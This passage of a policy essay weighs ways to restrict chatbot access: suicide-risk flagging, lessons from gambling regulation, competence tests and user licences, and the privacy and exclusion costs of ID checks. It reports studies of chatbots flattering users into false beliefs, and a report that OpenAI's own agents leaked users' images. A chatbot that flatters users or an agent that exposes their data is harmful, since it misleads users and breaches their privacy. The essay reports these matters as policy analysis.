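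With 9,985 people wrongly flagged and 1,350 rightly flagged, a response to these flags does more good than harm only if it helps each rightly flagged person at least 7.4 times as much as it hurts each wrongly flagged one. A helpline banner or a changed reply would probably meet that standard. For example, ChatGPT could ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and leave out details that would be dangerous if the answer were yes. A wrongly flagged pharmacist could say no and carry on.

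Locking accounts almost certainly fails, because the 9,985 users flagged by mistake would lose a lot and it isn't clear that the 1,350 flagged correctly would gain anything. Some of the 1,350 would lose the only place where they had mentioned suicide, and others would move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. The errors would also add up, as they do with repeated age predictions. If the company screened everyone weekly and its mistakes fell at random, rather than repeatedly on people like the crime novelist, about 41 percent of users who never showed any signs would lose their account within a year.

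A mild response may also do little good. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. But this measures how well ChatGPT follows the company's own guidelines, not whether fewer users hurt themselves. The clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, so experts often differ on what the chatbot should have written.

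### Recognising distress and predicting suicide

The screen in the table has a fairly easy task because it only has to recognise what someone has written. A company that wants to exclude people who are truly in danger has to predict what they will do, which psychiatrists have been trying to do for decades. In *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2017), Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that predictions had not improved over that time.

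Statistical models that draw on medical records are better at ranking patients by risk, but they have the same base-rate problem. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues reviewed such models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) and found that, in most of them, no more than about one in a hundred of the patients flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

Because of results like these, NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England's health service, tells clinicians in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should get treatment. Clinicians should find out what the person needs and help to keep them safe. That is good advice for chatbot companies too, because ChatGPT can respond to the student's remark about being a burden without first estimating how likely he is to die by suicide.

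Chatbot companies could find it easier than doctors to recognise immediate danger, because a psychiatrist may see a patient once a month, while ChatGPT may have a message that the patient typed ten minutes ago. To find out how much easier, researchers would have to compare private chats with records of who later came to harm, and many users would object to that.

### What gambling companies do

Gambling companies already screen large numbers of adults for harm. Britain's Gambling Commission requires online operators to monitor signs such as how much customers spend, how long they play and whether their habits change, and to act when they see a problem. It has also long required operators to let customers exclude themselves from gambling.

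A trial in Norway shows that a company can act usefully on a marker as crude as high spending. In *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (2019), Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,000 customers from the highest-spending 0.5 percent at Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, to get a phone call about their spending, a letter, or neither. Over the next 12 weeks, customers' expected losses, given their bets, fell by 29 percent in the phone group, 15 percent in the letter group and 3 percent in the group that got neither. The company didn't have to bar anyone. Some customers may have moved their gambling to other sites, which the company's records wouldn't show.

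A chatbot company could copy the phone call with a message such as "You've been here for five hours tonight. Is everything all right?" But long use is a worse marker of harm than heavy spending on gambling, because the spending is itself a large part of the harm, while someone who uses a chatbot for five hours may be writing a dissertation.

Britain also requires financial checks. Since February 2025, an online gambling company has had to look for signs of money trouble, such as bankruptcy, when a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by more than £150 in 30 days. These checks use public records, so most customers don't have to do anything. They can identify someone who is already in serious debt, but they miss a compulsive gambler who still has savings. There is much less evidence that these checks reduce harm than that the Norwegian phone calls do. There is no obvious equivalent check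 for chatbot users, because no public record shows that someone is lonely or losing touch with reality.

Self-exclusion is a better model for chatbots because people choose it for themselves. People in Britain can register with GAMSTOP, a free service that blocks them from every licensed online gambling company for six months, one year or five years. They can't cancel the block early. This suits people who want to stop gambling but don't trust themselves to, and Mill's and Feinberg's objections to paternalism don't apply to it.

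Even so, many people get around their own ban. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), Håkansson and Widinghoff surveyed 997 online gamblers in Sweden, which has a similar national scheme. Among those who had excluded themselves, 38 percent said they had gambled anyway. Few of the 997 had used the scheme, so the figure is imprecise. The survey also included only people who had gambled in the past year. That leaves out anyone who quit before then, so the figure probably understates how well self-exclusion works.

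A register for chatbots would be harder to enforce. Licensed gambling companies verify their customers' identities, so they can match them against GAMSTOP's list, but many chatbot companies know only a user's email address. Someone who had locked himself out of ChatGPT could return with a new email address. A total block would also take away help with work, which a gambling ban does not. If the lorry driver who enjoys his evening chats ever wanted to stop and couldn't, he might do better with a lock on companionship and late-night use that still let him ask about tachograph rules.

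### When people hide distress

Every kind of screening works less well if users learn to hide what it looks for. Pilots, for example, can lose their medical certificate, and with it their job, if they report a mental health problem. Hoffman, Aden and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022). Some 56 percent had avoided healthcare in some way because they feared losing the certificate, and 27 percent had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The pilots weren't a random sample, and those with something to hide may have been more likely to respond. But a chatbot company that locked the accounts of distressed users would give them a similar reason to hide their distress.

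People conceal suicidal thoughts even without such a penalty. In *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (2003), Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs studied 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. Among those whose last statement to staff about suicidal thoughts was recorded, 78 percent had denied having any. Some may have been telling the truth at the time, since such thoughts can return quickly.

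Account locks would be even harder to justify if users hid suicidal thoughts to avoid them. If a third of the 1,500 users showing signs stopped mentioning suicide after hearing that they could lose their accounts, the software would catch 900 of the 1,500, down from 1,350. It would still wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so only 8 percent of its flags would be correct. The 500 who stopped mentioning suicide would also no longer get the helpline or the more careful reply.

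Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. If someone says in a chat that they are younger, Anthropic reviews the account and disables it once it confirms that the user is a minor. A 17-year-old who wants to talk about self-harm therefore already has a good reason not to mention school or anything else that suggests their age.

An adult screen can avoid creating that incentive if the company promises that no one will lose their account just for talking about suicide or strange beliefs, and keeps the promise. Contacting another person is harder, because some users will say less if they think a friend might hear. OpenAI lets users choose the contact, warns them first and leaves out the details, which seems about right. The student is more likely to keep saying he feels like a burden if the usual response is a kind question about how he has been sleeping.

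## Tests of competence and user licences

A healthy man of 45 may trust a chatbot about the deadline for appealing his parking fine because he doesn't know that chatbots make things up. He isn't in distress, so a kind question about his sleep wouldn't help him, but a friend could explain the problem in a minute. Competence therefore looks like a fairer ground for restriction than age or illness, since people can acquire it and prove it by passing a test. But a test is worth imposing only if it measures the right thing and if people who know more about chatbots come to less harm.

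### What a competent user knows

At a minimum, the man needs to know that a chatbot can state a false deadline as confidently as a true one. Knowing which answers to check would help him more. A deadline is worth checking because a mistake costs money and the right date is printed on the notice.

He also needs to remember, which is harder, that a chatbot's agreement isn't evidence that he is right. If he complains about his ex-wife and the chatbot takes his side, he has learned very little, because it might have taken hers if she had told the story. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot while trying to work out a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of one instructed to supply evidence for whatever the user already believed.

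Knowing when to see a professional takes some knowledge of medicine or law as well as of chatbots, and no course on AI could cover everything a user might need. For example, a patient who does not know that grapefruit juice interferes with certain heart drugs has no reason to mention drinking it, so the chatbot may never receive that information.

A competent user has to reject a chatbot's bad answers, accept its good ones and know how to use them. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered incorrectly, which was more common than following an incorrect suggestion. In another 66, they followed correct guidance and still answered incorrectly.

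### Measuring competence

Researchers often measure "AI literacy" by asking people to rate themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gave 121 people eight such items, including one on how familiar they were with the limitations of generative AI. Fifteen of them agreed that they were *never* alert to privacy and security problems, but most had probably misread the item, as people often do with negative wording. If access to a chatbot depended on the score, people would also soon learn to give themselves the highest ratings.

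Self-ratings are a poor guide even when nobody has a reason to cheat. People don't know their own habits well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but actual use was 47 percent. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.01) between French pupils' self-ratings and how well they solved science problems using a chatbot.

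A written exam would be better, but it would mainly test whether someone can repeat that chatbots make mistakes. A practical exam would show people a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. This comes close to testing the skill that matters, except that people try harder in exams than in everyday use.

For *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles that tempt the solver into a wrong answer, along with an AI assistant that they had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong. In one experiment, half the participants could earn 20 cents and found out immediately whether their answer was correct. They rejected 42 percent of the faulty advice, compared with 20 percent for the other half, according to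 PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A licence exam would also reward careful checking, so people who pass may be much less careful in everyday use.

A practical exam might also partly measure intelligence. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were more likely to overrule faulty advice if they had scored well on a separate test of fluid reasoning. A licence that went mainly to people who do well on such tests would be hard to defend as a reward for learning.

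### Does knowing more protect people?

People who say they know a lot about AI aren't noticeably safer. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans solved 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got about 13 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample without AI averaged 9.5. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more and didn't solve more problems. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

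The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was only 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. The correlation may not be specific to AI, because someone who overrates their logic is likely to overrate their technical knowledge too. The results still undermine any plan to give people access to a riskier version of a chatbot because they say they are experts.

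ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 on the same problems, slightly better than the people using it. Many participants would have scored higher by copying its every answer. Deferring to a chatbot can be sensible when it is more reliable than the user, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, the model used in the study. An exam that gives marks for catching mistakes could therefore teach people to overrule a chatbot when it is right.

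In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year school students in Estonia to read either a basic introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text on how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong.

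| | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Right decision about the suggestion | 62.5% | 57% |

Only the rise in rejected correct suggestions was statistically significant. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a reduction in the acceptance of wrong suggestions. But the students seem to have become more suspicious without learning which suggestions to suspect. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with better results, including one in which a short caution to expect more mistakes on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance on an AI system.

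Practice seems to work better than reading. Clerc and colleagues gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which the pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer, tried it on a chatbot, judged the result and revised the question. Two days later, these pupils and a comparison group used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information it needed.

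The trained pupils accepted 51.5 percent of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7 percent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up 59 percent of the time, about twice as often as the others. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the trained pupils may have been stronger at science to begin with, and nobody retested them months later.

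Chatbot errors can still mislead people after longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the rest. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may have helped somewhat. But these doctors were working in their own field and had more training than any chatbot company is likely to require.

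#### Knowing about flattery

Warnings about flattery change people's opinions of a chatbot more than their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 adults discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this harms relationships.

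The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Several of the new chatbot laws require this kind of notice, and Mill's argument about labelling poisons would support it. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot a little less and think it less objective. But compared with people who saw no label, those who saw the stronger labels were about as sure they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment could have missed a very small benefit, but not one much larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

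*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports simulations in which a perfectly rational user knows that the chatbot may be flattering them. This user is less likely to spiral into a false belief than one who doesn't know, but can still do so, because the chatbot's replies contain some real information and the user can't tell exactly how much to discount. The paper also mentions two real people, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

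So training can improve how people work with a chatbot, at least for a few days, but there is only weak evidence that it protects them from flattery or dependence. The student who tells a chatbot that he is a burden could pass an exam on how language models work and still be in just as much danger.

### Driving licences, investment quizzes and pharmacists

People who want competence tests for AI users usually compare them with driving licences. Under a graduated licence, a new driver first practises under supervision, then drives alone with limits on late nights and young passengers, and finally drives without those limits. In *Graduated Driver Licensing for Reducing Motor Vehicle Crashes among Young Drivers* (2011), Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling reviewed 34 studies and found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15 percent after such schemes began.

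Graduated driving licences probably reduce crashes mostly by limiting driving in dangerous conditions, and the test itself may contribute little. When Roberts and Kwan reviewed school driving courses in 2001, they found no evidence that the lessons reduced crashes, and some evidence that they led teenagers to start driving sooner. Graduated licences may also delay some crashes rather than prevent them. Masten, Foss and Marshall compared American states in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), and found that strict schemes were associated with 26 percent fewer fatal crashes at 16 but 12 percent more at 18. One explanation is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and then started driving with less practice.

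Driving also differs from using a chatbot in ways that weaken the case for a test. Bad drivers can kill other people, so driving licences can be justified without paternalism. An examiner can see whether a learner stops at a red light, but nobody can see whether a chatbot user believes something false. And a driver who passed in 1990 can still drive a new car, while advice about what chatbots get wrong goes out of date within months.

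Tests for risky investments are more like what a chatbot company might introduce. Under European Union rules, a firm that sells complex products without advice must ask whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the customer doesn't, the firm must warn them, but they can usually still buy the product. Britain is stricter about cryptocurrency, and makes people who repeatedly fail wait a day before retaking the test.

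Such a quiz is easy to pass without knowing much. Suppose it has ten questions with four options each and a pass mark of eight. Someone who knows five answers and guesses the others has about a 10 percent chance of passing. With five attempts at fresh questions of the same difficulty, the chance rises to 42 percent, even if they learn nothing in between. The firm also earns money only when people pass, so it has little reason to make the questions hard.

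The results haven't been reassuring. European firms had been assessing customers in this way for about a decade when the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reported in 2018 that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements made largely with borrowed money. More people might have lost money without the assessments, but ESMA didn't think they were enough and limited how much any retail customer could borrow. Testing people on chatbots would be harder, because these contracts have one main danger, which a few questions can cover.

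Access to restricted medicines depends on a professional's competence rather than the user's. Someone buying a pharmacist-only drug doesn't need to understand how it interacts with other medicines, because the pharmacist asks what else they take. A prescription adds a doctor's judgement. Australia moved low-strength codeine from pharmacist-only sale to prescription in February 2018, and *Codeine Use and Harms in Australia* (Cairns et al., 2020) found that codeine poisonings reported to a poisons centre fell by about half. The result is impressive, but it doesn't include people who went without pain relief because they couldn't get an appointment.

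A pharmacist can act as an intermediary because a packet of codeine contains a known dose of a known substance. But a chatbot conversation can start with a recipe and end with a question about divorce, and having an intermediary approve each turn would remove most of the reason for using a chatbot. An intermediary is more practical when the chatbot is used for a single purpose, such as when a therapist supervises a patient's use of it between sessions. Even then, the therapist would need to be good at spotting the chatbot's errors, and the Pakistani doctors show that professional training doesn't guarantee this.

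### Proposals to license users

Few people have proposed licensing ordinary chatbot users, and neither New York's S9051B nor California's SB 1119 requires a test of what users know. The AI licences that American senators discussed in 2023 were for the companies that build the models, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Al Hamadi's opinion article for Gulf News, *Do we need a "License" to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, suggests that a licence or certificate, like a driving licence, could encourage responsible use and protect people from harm.

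The most detailed proposal is *The AI Driver's Licence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It would require anyone who uses "advanced" AI to take an online course on safety and ethics, pass an exam and show ID. An international body such as the standards organisation ISO would set the syllabus, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would penalise companies that served unlicensed users. The process would take 5 to 12 hours, cost little and involve no background check.

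The essay's best argument for a user licence is that rules for developers can't control what people do with a finished product, so a rule for users adds another layer of protection. A licence would also make more people aware of the risks and give investigators a register of who had access. The essay sensibly limits the licence to AI that could seriously threaten society. However, it would define such AI by the EU's "high-risk" category, which depends largely on what a system is used for and so doesn't suit a general-purpose chatbot well.

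The licence is mainly meant to prevent misuse, and an exam is a weak tool for that. A fraudster can learn the ethics answers as easily as anyone else, and may be more motivated to. The essay concedes that strict rules could drive people to foreign or illegal services. If all of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users needed the licence, they would have to spend 5 to 12 billion hours in total on the course, and many would presumably switch to another chatbot instead.

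A commenter on the essay objects that committees and pressure groups would write the test and use it to restrict competition. The commenter also doesn't want China or Russia to have a vote on what software people may use. This concern is plausible. The essay notes that Chinese rules already require AI-generated content to conform to the Communist Party's ideology, and a government that sets such rules could easily add questions about them to the test.

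### Who would fail

A written test also measures schooling and fluency in the language of the test. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, 28 percent of American adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, meaning they could manage only short, simple texts. Many of them would struggle with a quiz on the limitations of language models. They also have a lot to gain from a chatbot that can read an eviction letter aloud and explain it in Spanish.

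Literacy tests for voters show how officials can abuse a test of competence when they want certain people to fail. Southern US states used them to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests across most of the region. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court described a white applicant in Louisiana who passed a test on interpreting the state constitution by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". A registrar in Mississippi had rejected six Black applicants with university degrees.

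A computer-marked chatbot test would not give registrars that kind of discretion, and losing access to a chatbot is less serious than losing a vote. But whoever writes the questions would still decide what counts as competence, and the people who failed would have little influence over the questions. Chatbot companies could also use the test as a defence if a licensed user came to harm, by pointing out that he had certified that he understood the risks.

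Requiring people to show competence before they can use chatbots is also impractical, because people learn to use them mainly by using them. Clerc and colleagues' pupils improved after practising on a real chatbot. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a pilot that taught 30 high school students the limits of ChatGPT by having them run into those limits.

### Tutorials and tests that unlock

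A company can avoid most of these problems by teaching people at the moment they need it. For example, before a chatbot first sends emails or moves money on someone's behalf, the company could give them a three-minute exercise in which they look for the one wrong detail in a payment the chatbot has prepared. Everyone who finishes gets the feature, however many tries they need. The exercise can use speech and pictures, in whatever language the person speaks.

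The exercise should give immediate feedback, as Shaw and Nave did. Their participants also got money, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A three-minute tutorial is worthwhile, but it doesn't make a dangerous feature safe, since people still accepted most of the faulty advice even with both feedback and money.

Another option is to let a test unlock something extra. *The AI Driver's Licence* mentions a course in research ethics that takes about five hours, after which researchers can use patient records from a database called PhysioNet. Those who haven't taken it lose nothing they had before, and most people have no need for the records. A chatbot could work similarly for a user who wants to switch off reminders to check its answers. (Unlocking knowledge that could help someone kill thousands of people requires checking who the user is, which a quiz can't do.)

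Whether a test unlocks extras or excludes people depends on what they can get without passing it. A test for extras does the man no harm if the ordinary version answers his question about his parking fine. But if that version refuses legal questions until he passes, the company has excluded him, whatever it calls the test, and he may well miss the deadline while he studies.

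## Privacy costs and who is wrongly excluded

A user licence would require people to identify themselves, as age checks already ask many adults to do. When a woman shows her driving licence to buy wine, the shop can record at most that she bought wine. Over a month, the same woman may ask a chatbot about a lump in her breast, her feelings for a female friend, how to join a protest, and whether an old shoplifting conviction could get her deported. A company that attached her name to those questions could know things about her that her husband doesn't.

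Identity data can cause harm through breach, linkage or later use. In a breach, outsiders steal the data or find it unprotected. Linkage occurs when a lawful holder of the data connects a person's real name to what that person has said. In later use, the data serves a purpose other than the original check, such as advertising or a police inquiry. A safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent the others. A company that deletes a passport photo after an hour leaves thieves little to steal, but if it kept the name from the passport, it could still link that name to what the person has said.

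### Stolen documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had broken into a company that handled its customer support. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the attackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the support company had used to review appeals about age. Some of these users were therefore probably adults who had sent an ID only because an earlier check had got their age wrong.

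The size and cause of the breach are disputed. SecurityWeek reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million ID photos. According to the privacy software company Proton, the support company, 5CA, denied being hacked or handling government IDs for Discord but acknowledged that human error may have played a part.

In September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported a much larger theft. Criminals were selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, including Krebs's own. Nine friends and relatives whose licences were for sale had all been travelling at about the time stamped on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz, and another man had shown his licence at a cannabis shop. The site traced the scans to IDScan, whose machines read licences for businesses. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers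 offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach three days later, in a notice that it told search engines not to list.

These scans seem to have come from in-person ID checks rather than websites, so showing ID in person is safer only if the clerk looks at the card without copying it.

A short retention period limits the damage from a quick theft much more than from a long one, because someone who stays inside the system can copy each scan before the company deletes it. IDScan has said it performs more than 21 million checks a month. If it had deleted every scan after seven days, a thief who broke in once would have found about five million. But the sellers said they had been copying new data for over a year, and their stock grew by nearly 400,000 licences in a day.

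Someone whose face scan is stolen can't replace their face the way they could replace a bank card. One security researcher told KrebsOnSecurity that the scans could expose people fleeing domestic violence, who can't change their appearance enough to fool image-matching software.

Companies that check identities have been breached before. Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached, Exposing Private Info* (2024) covered a breach at a firm that worked for Uber and TikTok. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) also lists a leak from Tea, an app where women warn one another about men they have dated. Tea asked women for a selfie or an ID to prove they were women. In July 2025 it exposed about 13,000 of those images, and a second leak that month exposed private messages, some about abortions. Chatbot users who had to prove their identity would face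 roughly the same risk, because the company could hold both their proof of identity and their private conversations.

Chatbot companies can leak the secrets too. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its own AI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, but declined to say whether the images showed real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service of that size, but the leak shows that keeping IDs with a separate company doesn't protect what people upload to the chatbot.

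### What the checker keeps

OpenAI's arrangement with Persona addresses the risk of a breach fairly well, because Persona deletes the images within seven days and never passes them on. OpenAI says users may cover the document number, but their full name must be visible.

The arrangement is weaker against linkage, because Persona may send OpenAI an exact date of birth when "over 18" would do. In a town of 10,000 people whose birth dates are spread evenly over 70 years, about two-thirds of residents would have a date of birth that no one else in town shares. If the chats also revealed the user's sex, the share who could be singled out would rise to about 82 percent. So if a user has mentioned her town and her husband, OpenAI could often combine those details with her birth date to work out who she is. OpenAI says it stores the date securely and uses it only as its privacy policy allows.

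Users also have to trust promises to delete their data, because they cannot verify that this happens. In a test with Discord, Persona could store information for up to seven days, according to a help page that Discord later removed. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the company deleted the data immediately after each check (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Both statements could be true if seven days was only an upper limit.

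Gioino also reports that researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's code on the open internet. The files listed 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press about a person. Song replied that the code was already on every user's device, that it was not a serious vulnerability, and that clients choose only the checks they need. The files show that turning an age check into a background check would take little technical work, but they didn't leak anyone's ID, and nothing in Gioino's account suggests that OpenAI runs watchlist or bad-press searches on its users.

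Companies or governments could later put age checks to other uses. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warns that smaller chatbot companies, which need money more than OpenAI does and attract less scrutiny, may be tempted to use age-check data to target ads. Character.AI's terms already allowed it to share user data with advertising partners. On the government side, Lueks and colleagues point out that any tool that can prove age online could also prove nationality or residence status. Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to do so until September.

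The table sets the main safeguards against the three risks.

| Safeguard | Breach | Linkage | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the image soon after the check | Leaves less for a thief to find in one visit | Doesn't remove a name or birth date already copied from it | Prevents reuse of the image |
| Using an outside checker that reports only an age | Moves the images to the checker | Keeps the name from the chatbot company, but the checker may learn which chatbot the person uses | Depends on contracts and law |
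| Checking age on the user's own device | Creates no new central store | The chatbot company gets only a result | Depends on the device maker |
| A credential that proves only "over 18" | The chatbot company holds no document to steal | Prevents tracing through the proof, if well designed | Governments could still demand proof of other facts |

A credential protects privacy only if it is well designed. Lueks and colleagues explain that a private credential must also keep its issuer from seeing where people use it. A simpler system, in which the issuer hands out batches of single-use tokens, doesn't do this. A bank that issued such tokens could work with a chatbot company to identify who had used each one.

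Lavermicocca and colleagues compared European rules on age checks for pornography and found that only France's and Italy's explicitly required at least one option with "double anonymity". Under that design, no single company can connect a person's legal identity with the site they visit.

### Whether people ask less

A woman who has found a lump may decide not to ask a chatbot about it if she expects her name to be attached to the question. This deterrence, which lawyers call a chilling effect, does the most harm when the question is embarrassing and the answer is important.

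Polls suggest that people are less willing to prove their age to more intimate services. In the British poll cited by Lueks and colleagues, 19 percent of people said they would do so for a dating app, about half as many as for social media. In Australia, fewer than 5 percent of adults fully trusted online platforms to store their information securely, and almost half did not trust them at all. But people don't always act as they tell pollsters they will, and many who object to an ID check would probably complete one if they couldn't use ChatGPT without it.

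Experiments on anonymity give better evidence about candour. In *Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions* (2000), Anthony Ong and David Weiss asked students whether they had cheated. About 74 percent admitted it when their answers were anonymous, compared with 25 percent when the researchers knew who they were and promised confidentiality. A chatbot company that holds a user's verified name can offer confidentiality but not anonymity.

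People also read less about sensitive subjects when they think someone may be watching. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell sharply after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Those readers feared the government, though, whereas people who worry about an age check may fear a data leak more than an investigation.

There is little evidence about chatbots in particular. *LLMs for health* (2026), a survey, found that people who saw greater risks in chatbots were less willing to tell them about health matters, while those who saw greater benefits were more willing. It didn't test an identity check, and confiding in chatbots may lead people to think them safer. A company could test whether ID checks deter sensitive questions by asking a random half of new users for ID and comparing how many in each half later asked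 about health, sex or the law. Until a company does this, it is reasonable to expect some deterrent effect but not to estimate its size.

How often people have to prove they qualify probably matters too. A Tennessee law makes age checks expire after 60 minutes. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) criticises this because repeated demands for sensitive data could deter lawful users. Under the same rule, someone who used a chatbot throughout an eight-hour working day would need eight checks.

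An age check doesn't have to record who the user is, since a face estimate needs no name and a well-designed credential doesn't reveal one. EFF, an American digital rights group, therefore overstates the case when it argues that every age check must record identity, and that the GUARD Act could let companies link every chat to a verified identity. It is more convincing when it says that people such as undocumented migrants, transgender people, dissidents and survivors of abuse avoid identity checks. Many of them have questions they can't safely ask anyone nearby.

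### People who can't pass the check

Most adults have some identity document, but it may be out of date or not the type required. Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer (2024), in *Who Lacks ID in America Today?*, estimated that nearly 21 million adult US citizens had no current driving licence, and that about 2.6 million had no government photo ID of any kind. About 18 percent of Black adults had no licence, compared with 5 percent of white adults. Persona accepts passports and several other documents, which brings the number excluded closer to 2.6 million. The problem is bigger outside rich countries. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, though more than half of them are children.

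Migrants with papers can often pass Persona's check, since it accepts residency permits and American work permits. Migrants without legal status may hold a valid foreign passport but be afraid to upload it. Song has denied that Persona has any relationship with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, but these migrants have no way to verify that and could be deported if it is untrue.

Face checks don't require documents, but their error rates differ between groups. In NIST's May 2026 results, the Onfido algorithm wrongly classified 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men as under age, according to Biometric Update. Adult men would therefore have to find an ID about twice as often as women. These error rates were still the lowest NIST had recorded for women and the second lowest for men.

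Some age-estimation models were also less accurate for women and people of colour, according to research cited by Lueks and colleagues. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) found that small changes in appearance altered the result more often for Indian, Black and Middle Eastern faces than for others. The gaps are narrowing, and Biometric Update reports that one company, Innovatrics, has cut its average error for East African faces to below 3.5 years. A check with a low average error can still perform poorly for one group near the cut-off age, so a chatbot company should measure how many adults in each group its own check turns away.

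Bad photos can also cause a document check to fail. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that failures to match two pictures of the same person, such as a selfie and an ID photo, depend strongly on image quality. Someone with an old phone and poor lighting may therefore fail both the face check and the document check meant to correct it.

Disabled people are largely missing from these numbers. NIST breaks its age-estimation results down by age, sex and region of birth, but not by disability. A blind man may be unable to centre his face in an outline on the screen, a woman with a tremor may blur every picture, and software trained on typical faces may misjudge someone with a facial difference. All three could particularly value a chatbot that reads documents aloud or types for them.

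Some checks also rely on each person having their own device. About one in ten American adults has no smartphone, according to Pew Research. If a grandmother shares a tablet with her grandson, a device signal will be wrong for one of them, and software that guesses age from behaviour will base its guess on a mix of their questions. Guessing also disadvantages people who leave little data. Discord users whose age the software can't infer from existing data have to scan their face or upload an ID to avoid the teen settings, according to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026).

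Young people without a safe parent, such as the girl whose stepfather hits her, face a different obstacle when a system requires an adult to approve or link an account. About 340,000 American children were in foster care in 2023, and for many of them it is unclear which adult could give approval, or whether that adult will still be looking after them next month. If a rule requires a parent's approval, these children need another adult who can give it, such as a school counsellor or a social worker.

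#### What they lose

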